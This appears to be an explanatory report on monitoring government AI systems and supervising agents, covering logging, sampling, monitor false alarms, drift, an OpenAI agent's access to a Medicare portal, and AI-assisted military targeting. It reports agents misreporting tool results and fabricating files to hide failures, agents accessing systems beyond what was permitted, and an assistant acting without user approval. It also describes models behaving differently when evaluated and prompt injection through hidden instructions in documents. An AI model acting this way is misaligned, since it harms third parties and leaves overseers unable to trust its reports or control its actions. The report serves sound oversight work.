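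The broadest account of the difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records what practitioners find hard but does not measure how often monitoring misses an error. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the literature review stops in June 2025, so the findings predate much of the current use of AI agents.

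### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Category | What it asks | Government example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A benefits agency checks each month whether summaries still mention every hospital letter |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? | A defence portal records outages and slow responses during an exercise |
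| Human factors | How do people and the system work together? | An immigration department records how often caseworkers open the transcript behind a summary |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | A procurement office searches bids for hidden text that tells the model to rank them first |
| Compliance | Does its use follow the rules? | A public hospital checks that staff put patient records only into approved tools |
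| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | A welfare department compares how many people lose payments in regions with and without the tool |

A system can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, a chatbot that never goes offline may still give wrong answers. Outages are much easier to count than wrong answers, and workshop participants mentioned the tendency to rely on whatever data is at hand, which researchers call the streetlight effect. The user counts for GenAI.mil are an example of this effect.

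Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, since the subject made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research. That would be a serious gap for any agency that relies on staff review, because whether staff really check the output depends on human factors.

### What logs record

A useful log for generative AI records the prompt, the documents the model received, its output, the model version and the user's edits. If a claimant complains that a decision based on a model's summary ignored a hospital letter, the agency can check whether the model received the letter. If it did, the summary left the letter out, and if it didn't, the fault probably lies in the scanning or filing.

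The log has to keep the output itself, because running the prompt again may produce different text. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this variability makes incidents hard for investigators to reproduce.

The share of drafts that staff edit is an ambiguous measure of quality. If staff used to change 30% of drafts and now change 10%, the model may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading the drafts. Recording whether they opened the source would help distinguish these explanations, although people can open a file without reading it. If managers rewarded low edit rates, the measure would become even less reliable, because staff would have a reason to leave bad drafts unchanged.

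The records of a single case are also often scattered across systems. The prompt may be on the AI platform, the claimant's file in a case-management system, and the final letter in someone's email. Unless all three carry the same case number, it is hard to trace an error in the letter to the AI output that caused it.

Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former service members, can paste patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and use the result in medical records. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), reports that the VA had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work or to identify notes written with their help. The inspectors found some evidence of clinical use in an app where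 staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. If one of those prompts produced notes that omitted patients' allergies, the VA would struggle to find the affected records.

The VA monitors a similar tool much more closely. Ambient AI Scribe listens to appointments and drafts notes, and the department classifies it as high-impact, so the stricter requirements of M-25-21 apply. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and did not classify them as high-impact. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while the chat tools write new text. An error in either kind of note could cause a patient the same harm, but the VA could look for patterns only in the Scribe's notes.

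Even complete logs are of little use to an organisation that can't search and interpret them. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* makes this point about the US cybersecurity agency's advice, which covers computer systems in general. It also raises the question of whether an organisation would notice if its logging deteriorated. An agency's logs also don't cover a caseworker's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

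### How many outputs must people review?

A log doesn't show whether a summary is accurate, so reviewers have to compare some summaries with their sources. Suppose one summary in 1,000 has a serious error, so the error rate p is 0.001, and reviewers pick n summaries at random. Each summary has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

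If 1 summary in 1,000 has a serious error, a sample of 300 summaries has a 26% chance of including at least one. About three times in four, the reviewers will find nothing. That result supports, with 95% confidence, only the conclusion that fewer than about 1 summary in 100 has a serious error, but a manager could easily conclude that the tool makes none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewers need to check about 3,000 summaries. At 45 minutes each, that takes 2,250 hours, more than most people work in a year.

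The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they catch only 60%, the chance of finding an error in 300 summaries falls to 16%, and they would need to check about 5,000 summaries to raise it to 95%. The agency can't know what share of errors its reviewers catch without testing them.

Sampling works much better for common errors. VA OIG cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were major. Reviewers who compared 300 such notes with their sources would very probably find several serious errors.

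An agency can find more errors for the same effort by concentrating its checks on long files or on decisions with severe consequences. The results will then overstate how common errors are across all files, so part of the sample should remain random. Comparing groups of claimants also takes extra files. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of its members, too few to reveal a small difference in how the tool treats the group.

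### Automated monitors and false alarms

Software can check every output, which people can't. An agency can use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, for example by whether it contains a social security number. It can also have one language model grade another's outputs against written instructions, a technique known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

When harmful outputs are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

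| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

About one alert in 112 flags a harmful output. If each alert takes five minutes to review, staff would spend about 840 hours on them, and ten harmful outputs would still go undetected. Reviewers who have just dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

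The monitor is still worth having if the harm is serious. Someone who read outputs at random would find one harmful output in 10,000, so the alerts save a great deal of reading. The agency could pass the alerts to a second monitor with the same error rates. About 181 alerts would remain, 81 of them real, but the two monitors together would miss 19 harmful outputs. These figures hold only if the monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same things. Before buying a monitor, an agency should ask how many alerts to expect at its own volume of use and how many of them will be real.

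To measure accuracy, the supplier needs examples with known right answers. Practitioners call these answers "ground truth", and Rao and colleagues list the lack of them as a barrier to monitoring. An agency could assemble examples of social security numbers in a day, but to establish what a correct summary should say, someone has to read every file first. In other work, the right answer becomes known late, as when an appeal overturns a benefits decision a year afterwards, or never. If an intelligence assessment predicts an attack that doesn't happen, the prediction may have been wrong, or the precautions may have worked.

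Using a model as the grader doesn't solve this problem, because it may miss omissions even when it has the file, as the tests on clinical notes showed. The agency can compare the grader's marks with those of human reviewers, but then it still needs the reviewers it hoped to replace. Workshop participants asked how to combine human and automated grading, and Rao and colleagues list this among the field's open questions.

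Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but developers report that this method has become less reliable. Rao and colleagues also cite findings that models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

Existing security software covers only part of the risk. It monitors networks, devices and logins, but ExecutiveGov reports that it may not detect changes in a model's behaviour or prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a procurement bid containing hidden instructions may look like any other document to this software.

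### Reports from users and staff

People who use a system notice things that no automated monitor can, such as a summary that contradicts what a client said that morning. But most don't report what they notice. One workshop participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. It could double because the model got worse or because a manager reminded staff about the report button.

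People affected by a decision may be better placed to notice an omission, but they often don't know that AI contributed to it. A claimant who notices that a decision letter leaves out a relapse will probably blame the caseworker.

Formal incident systems can also miss AI's role. VA hospitals report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The system's design probably explains this, although it is possible that the chat tools had never contributed to an error. The reporting form had no category for AI, and a patient safety manager would usually classify an incident by what happened to the patient. A wrong dose would be recorded as a medication error even if a chat tool had written the note.

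The VA now plans to add an AI category and teach staff to recognise such events, with a target date of April 2027. This should help when staff know that AI wrote a note. Otherwise they will have no reason to choose the new category, so the VA also needs a way to label AI-written notes. The AI incident programme in the US House's defence bill would face the same difficulty.

Public databases of AI incidents have other weaknesses. Each uses its own criteria, and they depend heavily on news coverage. The term "AI incident" has no settled definition, and some workshop participants didn't know whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same channel as a security flaw.

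MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to extend its advice on cyberattacks to AI systems, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and to examine what evidence logs should preserve. The plans follow a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). Agencies that want to set up reporting now will have to design much of it themselves.

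### Drift and model updates

An error rate can go out of date even if the agency measured it well, because a system's inputs or performance can change after launch. Practitioners call this "drift". The work may change, for example when a ministry introduces a new form or when a new rule makes a once minor fact decisive. Users may also come to trust the system more or give it harder tasks.

Suppliers also change their products. When the VA inspectors did their review, neither chat tool could search the web. By the time they published it in June 2026, the VA had reported that Copilot Chat's web search was on. Clinicians were using a tool with the same name, but it could now draw on web pages, which might contain errors. Workshop participants said it was difficult to keep up with rapid releases and to check new features before staff start using them. The House proposal to put new models onto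 Pentagon platforms quickly could leave even less time for these checks.

An agency can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of, say, 200 files for which specialists have already listed the important facts. After every update, it runs the system on these files several times, because outputs vary, and investigates if the score falls below a limit it chose in advance. This catches changes in the model but not changes in the work, because the test files stay the same. To catch changes in the work, the agency has to keep sampling new cases and adding some of them to the set.

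Small changes in the rate of a rare error are very hard to detect. Suppose the rate of serious errors doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000 summaries. In a sample of 3,000, reviewers should now find about six errors instead of three. But by chance they will still find three or fewer about 15% of the time, even if they recognise every error. An office that produces 500 summaries a week needs six weeks to produce that sample, and the supplier may have released another version by then.

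Security is another reason to keep monitoring after launch. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI. The institute says the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. The case for continuous monitoring is strong, but a particular monitor may still miss a particular attack.

### Privacy, classified networks and suppliers

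Organisations often have the most reason to restrict their most detailed logs. Prompts to a benefits tool contain medical histories, and storing them creates another copy for someone to steal or misuse. Removing names is not always enough, because timestamps and details of the activity may still identify the user.

Some tools therefore report only aggregate patterns. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, which the AI company Anthropic uses to study conversations with its models while protecting users' privacy. Its developers acknowledge that Clio trades off detail against privacy and cannot definitively establish what a user intended. An aggregate report might show that many caseworkers ask for summaries of disability files, but not that one summary left out a letter from the file. An agency that needs both kinds of information could keep full logs briefly, let only a few reviewers open them,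 and keep the aggregate figures longer.

Classified work is harder to monitor. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant asked how to do it in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks, but they record no answer. The monitoring software would have to run inside the network, and only people with the right clearance could review its alerts. A supplier without access would not see failures there, so it could not warn other customers about them. These limits will affect more people if the Pentagon extends frontier models to its secret and top secret networks, as officials plan.

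On any network, suppliers and agencies each have only part of the relevant information. A supplier knows what changed between two versions of a model, but much of this is proprietary. Its privacy commitments to other customers may also prevent it from sharing their records. The agency knows what a text was for and may learn what happened next. The contract largely determines how much usage data they share with each other.

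Agencies aren't learning much from one another's contracts. In a report on AI purchases across the federal government, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists performance monitoring among the government's long-standing problems in acquiring technology. FedScoop reports that officials at four agencies, including the defence and veterans' departments, told the auditors they were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. One office may therefore have negotiated good terms on testing or data rights without other offices hearing of them.

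### Who has time to look?

Every method so far needs a person to read a file or investigate an alert. Workshop participants said that monitoring was expensive and qualified staff were hard to find, and one warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. According to GAO, the VA has reported difficulties with its technical resources, its budget and hiring AI staff. Two small teams promoted the clinical use of its chat tools, while one team's online discussion site alone had 10,997 active users over 90 days.

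A VA leader told the inspectors that guidance was to push risk management down to the "lowest reasonable level", which in practice left much of the responsibility with individual users. That may work for errors a clinician can see in a single note, but it can't reveal a pattern. A doctor who restores a missing allergy three times in a month can't know that colleagues at 40 other hospitals are doing the same unless someone collects and compares their corrections. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) makes continuous monitoring one of five pillars for the auditor's own use of AI, but an agency that adopts such a policy still has to pay people to carry it out.

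### After the text leaves the system

Most monitoring ends when someone copies the system's output into another document. A platform may record that a police officer asked for an interview summary, but not that a prosecutor relied on it eight months later. Even an accurate summary could cause harm if the prosecutor took it for a full account.

To detect this kind of harm, an agency has to measure outcomes such as appeals, complaints and later corrections. It also needs a label that stays with the text, so that it can compare cases where staff used AI with cases where they didn't. That comparison can mislead if staff use AI mainly for simple cases, which probably lead to fewer appeals anyway. Assigning the tool to cases at random would avoid this problem. Even then, appeals take months, and not everyone who was harmed appeals.

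Some harms are spread too thinly to show up in any individual case. Suppose summaries slightly understate claimants' symptoms, and caseworkers who use them refuse 12% of claims instead of 11%. No claimant could tell that theirs was one of the extra refusals, and no reviewer would find an obvious mistake in the file. A randomised comparison could detect the difference, but the agency would need about 16,000 claims with summaries and 16,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

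## What changes when the system acts on its own?

An appeal may reveal that a summary misled a caseworker, but only months later. An agent changes records and sends messages itself, so it can cause harm much sooner, possibly before an official reads its report.

### Plan, tool call, result, next step

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that cyber security agencies from five countries released in May, lists an agent's parts as the model, tools, outside data sources, a memory and a way of planning.

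These parts work in a cycle. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, which is a short request such as "find today's unread messages". The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then chooses its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the software reaches a set limit.

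Because each step an agent takes builds on earlier results, an early mistake can spread. Suppose a benefits agency gives an agent access to a shared mailbox, the case records and the system that posts letters. A woman writes to say that her father, Thomas Reid, has moved. The agency has two claimants of that name, and the agent picks the wrong one, replaces his address and sends a letter confirming the change. The letter matches the record because the agent has just changed the record. An official who reads only the letter will find nothing wrong, but the next letter meant for the other Mr Reid, which may contain medical details, will go to a stranger's house.

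A milder case came to light in Australia in August. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, described an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal. If the user had checked only the final result, they would have seen the booking they asked for but not the harm to the other customer.

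An agent's account of its work is not a reliable check either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents called a real tool with the wrong settings, misreported what a tool had returned, or concealed a failure by fabricating files. If the benefits agent reports "address updated, letter sent", someone has to compare that with the log of what the software did.

They also argue that testing before launch can't cover every sequence of actions, since agents are built to work without step-by-step instructions. An agency can reduce this problem by limiting the agent's tools. An agent that can only read one mailbox and draft replies can fail in far fewer ways than one that can also change records and make payments.

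### Which steps can the agency undo?

A person can block an action only between the tool call and the moment the software carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues call an approval at that point "action gating". For the benefits agent, a sensible arrangement might look like this:

| Step | Can the agency undo it? | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message | No, but reading changes no record | No, if the agent can open only this mailbox |
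| Find the matching case | Yes, until the agent acts on the match | No |
| Change the address | Yes, if the system keeps the old address and nobody has used the new one | Yes |
| Draft the letter | Yes | No |
| Send the letter | No | Yes |

The address change shows that an action can often be reversed only for a limited time. An official can restore the old address on Tuesday afternoon, but if another system prints a payment notice that night, restoring the address on Wednesday won't bring back the notice. Reading also carries some risk, because a message could contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to take further steps.

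The approval screen needs to show the original message and the other possible match. If it shows only the new address and a button, the official has no reason to suspect there is a second Thomas Reid.

Requiring approval for every step would leave less time for the steps that matter. Suppose the mailbox receives 200 such messages a day and one official supervises the agent for seven and a half hours. With two approvals per message, the official has a little over a minute for each approval, but with five that falls to 27 seconds, and most of the approvals are for steps that could do little harm.

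The five-country guidance similarly asks organisations to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In further advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested logging actions, raising alerts about unauthorised behaviour and having a way to halt the agent. Halting an agent prevents further actions but can't undo those it has already taken, such as sending a letter.

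### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are concerned with overseers like the official with 400 approvals a day. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents demand a lot of the people who supervise them and also wear down the abilities that supervision needs.

The argument starts with an official who wants the mailbox cleared but is also supposed to stop the agent when it goes wrong. Each approval request interrupts the work, and the quickest way to resume it is to agree. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

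An official who wants to look more closely has to work through a long record of the model's written reasoning, its changing plans, the tools it called and what each one returned. The agent produces this record faster than anyone can read it. When several agents work together, the record also includes their exchanges, and one agent may fail to pass on something that another needed. The official may not be able to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent chose the first Thomas Reid.

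People who mostly watch also lose situation awareness, meaning they no longer perceive and understand what is going on around them. A caseworker who handled the mailbox by hand would have searched for Thomas Reid and seen two claimants with that name. An official who has spent a month approving the agent's choices may not remember that some claimants have identical names.

The argument goes back to the irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. If the agent handles 999 messages correctly, the official has agreed 999 times without ever practising how to match a message to a case.

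### What the evidence supports

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reviews other people's research and reports no measurements of its own. Some parts of its argument have much better support than others.

Over-reliance on AI advice is well documented, including in the experiments with physicians and radiologists, and there is direct evidence that people also take shortcuts with agents. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but someone who read only a plan to "update the claimant's address" could not tell which Mr Reid the agent had chosen.

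The evidence of boredom and lost attention comes mostly from people's own accounts. One developer complained that approving an agent's work made the loop "stultifying". Such accounts are believable, especially given research on monitoring other automated systems, but they can't show how many more errors a bored official misses.

The claim that supervising agents causes a lasting decline in skill is mainly an inference. Much of the research behind it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised an agent. An official who stops answering letters might get worse at it even if a colleague supervised the agent. In that case lost practice would cause the decline, and regular work without the agent might be enough to prevent it. Approval fatigue does come from supervising, but it may pass after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues call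 for empirical research on how these effects develop in different workplaces.

Their most speculative claim is that poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers often train or evaluate models using people's reactions, including whether they approve an output. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't document a case of it. An agency's contract could bar the developer from training on its approvals, but the developer may still have trained the model on other customers' approvals.

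### Will people adapt, or will the systems improve?

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. They also argue that agents change quickly, so a supervisor who has learned one agent's habits may soon be supervising another with different faults. This seems the better reply, especially for agencies whose suppliers update models every few months.

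Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Some of their proposals are improvements of this kind, such as letting an official review a whole piece of work at once. For the benefits mailbox, the official would make one decision per message, with a little over two minutes for each. But a tired official would still have to read the screen, and logs can't reduce the number of messages or change a manager's targets.

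Mitchell and colleagues reply to the most ambitious objection, that developers will align agents so well with people's intentions that close supervision becomes unnecessary. They argue that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences is only as good as the judgment behind those preferences. Events this year support their caution. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents in which agents took actions their users did not intend.

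An agency has good reason to limit the number of approval requests if reviewers stop reading them by mid-afternoon. It can do this before it knows whether reviewers also get worse at the job over the long term.

### More than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's platform had more than 100,000 custom agents by early July, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by the department's chief AI officer. That was about one agent for every 17 users.

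Apparently any user can make an agent. MeriTalk reports that the platform includes an agent designer, and that Maj. Christopher Clark, who leads the US Marine Corps' work on AI, suggested showing staff how to use such features in their daily jobs. He also said that users with some scripting experience would soon be able to build more advanced automations. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) notes that the platform serves military, civilian and contractor staff.

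It is much less clear who reviews the agents. None of these three reports names a person or office that checks an agent before its first use or afterwards. The department may well have an internal process, but a thorough one would take a lot of staff time. At one hour per agent, reviewing each one once would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 people working full-time for a year, and many agents would need another review when the underlying model changed.

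How much this matters depends on what the agents can do. The published count doesn't separate agents that only draft text from those that can change a record or send a message. If most are little more than saved instructions for writing one kind of memo, having the user read the memo may be enough of a check. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, said at a MeriTalk event in July that the department was using agents for common paperwork problems and keeping them away from "the pointy end of the spear".

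That may not last. Collins reports that a 180-day pilot announced in May would place AI experts in operational units to bring the technology into live missions and support battlefield decisions. Mistakes in some paperwork can also be serious. Edwards reports that the department is trying out agents in its process for authorising new software on its systems. If an agent wrongly records that a security requirement has been met, the official who signs the authorisation may rely on a check that nobody made.

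When any user can build an agent, the builder is probably also its user and its only overseer. A sergeant who makes an agent to sort leave requests knows the leave rules, which helps in overseeing it. But the sergeant may move to another post and leave the agent to a successor who doesn't know what it was told to do.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website that provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Neither the company nor the government noticed for weeks. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research spending on medicine.

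The harm was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The information it did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay is more worrying. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament.

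| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

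The longest delay was between the incident and its discovery. OpenAI found the incident only because it was searching past test and training runs after its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face in July. The agent's answer about medical spending might have been accurate, so someone who checked only the answer could have missed how the agent got it.

The website's owner was no better able to detect the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it might never have been discovered without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

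OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The weakness in the website remained open during those weeks, although checking a finding before reporting it is normally sensible. Kwon told the hearing that the company should have notified the government even with only partial information. The company also sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard of the incident only nine days after the email arrived.

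Reviewing an agent's past actions at this scale is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its wider search, in which AI models helped review about 50 petabytes of data. A benefits agency could not afford that, so before it switches an agent on, it needs to decide which actions to log and flag.

Monitoring actions as they happen seems to shorten the delay considerably. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let the company alert the New South Wales government to a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is the company's own account of one case, and it doesn't include how many incidents the alarm misses.

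In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies should have to report such incidents. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation next year, along with a regulator that can impose penalties. A reporting duty could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident.

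Errors in an agent's ordinary work may be even harder to notice. An alarm for forbidden internet use would not have gone off when the benefits agent changed the wrong Mr Reid's address, because changing addresses was part of its job.

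## What does human judgement require in military decisions?

An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building can't undo it, unlike an official who notices in time that an agent has changed the wrong Mr Reid's address. Armed forces usually describe their AI as decision support, which leaves the decision to a commander. This protects people only if the commander can tell when a recommendation is wrong, and several people and programs have already worked on it by the time the commander sees it.

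### From a sensor to an approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone has filmed lorries arriving at night at a warehouse on the edge of a town, and an intercepted message mentions supplies. An informant says that families who fled the fighting are sleeping inside.

An analyst has hundreds of items like these to read, so a language model condenses them. The drone operator wrote that the warehouse "may be" a supply point, but the model's summary presents this as certain and leaves out the informant. A ranking tool puts the warehouse near the top of the day's list because three reports mention it, though all three repeat the same intercepted message. A targeting officer then nominates it for attack, with a suggested weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. A military lawyer advises whether the attack would be lawful. The commander gets one page, which includes the line "no known civilian presence".

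The commander can't tell from the page whether that line means that a drone crew watched the building for two days and saw no families, or that nobody looked.

| Step | What a language model could do | What the approver may no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and reports | Translate or transcribe them | How sure the source was, and how the source knew |
| Summary | Condense many reports into one | Reports it left out, and doubts it smoothed over |
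| Ranking | Score the reports or explain their order | Low-ranked items, and several reports that share one origin |
| Target nomination | Draft the case for an attack | The age of the imagery, and other explanations for it |
| Legal review | Find the rules and draft the advice | Which facts the lawyer checked and which came from the nomination |
| Commander's approval | Write the briefing and answer questions | Disagreement among the staff |

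The lawyer and the commander both count as human reviewers, but if they work from the same nomination, neither can recover the informant's report. Extra reviewers add little when they all rely on the same document. The British rule that staff should identify alternative sources would help, as would a page with the date of the newest image, the name of the person who last looked for civilians, and any report that contradicted the recommendation.

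### What the law leaves to a person

The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind its forces.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that held ammunition last spring may now hold grain and no longer qualify. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the treaty requires attackers to presume it is civilian. A language model can collect evidence about how people use the building, but someone has to decide whether that evidence is recent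 and strong enough.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but no formula converts the deaths of forty civilians and the destruction of a week's supply of ammunition into a common unit. The military advantage also depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and a model could argue fluently either that the harm is excessive or that it is not.

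The duty to take precautions requires people to verify the target as far as is feasible, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For the warehouse, that might mean sending another drone or attacking the lorries on the open road. Both options take time, so somebody needs the authority to delay the strike.

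The treaty places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people. It doesn't specify how much of the work they may leave to software. A new treaty might not settle this either. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that talks in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, after Russia objected. Such rules might not cover the warehouse attack, because a commander approves it.

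### Maven, and the language models connected to it

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the main American system of this kind. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and text so that staff can plan strikes in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

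US forces used Maven in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven helped identify the highest-priority targets and choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

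Much of Maven is not generative, and less is public about the language models that work with it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Identifying a point of interest is different from nominating a target, but one can lead to the other once an analyst looks into it. A place that the model passes over may never get a second look, which may spare the people there but could also leave a launcher free to fire the next day.

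The clearest public example concerns logistics. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 apps inside Maven in the first two weeks of the war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which cites comments by the command's chief data and AI officer to DefenseScoop. One app summarised State Department cables about matters such as overflight restrictions. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken hours when staff did it. These tools almost certainly used language models. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and they don't measure accuracy. The team had to deliver each first version within 24 hours, which leaves little time to check, for example, whether the cable tool misses a country that has just closed its airspace.

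*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm, although supporters say AI targeting protects civilians by making strikes more precise. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the Maven software arrived in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. But the US military also loosened its targeting rules and moved strike approval down the chain of command in those years, so the figures can't isolate Maven's effect. They are a good reason to doubt the claim of greater precision, but poor evidence that the software caused the deaths. Early Maven also predated today's language models.

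### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the death toll at at least 175.

The Intercept, citing two US officials, also reported in March that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and one other place.

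The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, there was still no final accounting, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. Other officials told The Straits Times that it had been nearly complete for months, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. In late November Banner and Backbone cited legal scholars who wrote that Washington had still not acknowledged the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*, the US has said that it never intentionally targets civilians, but an accusation of indiscriminate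 attack is different from an accusation of deliberately attacking civilians.

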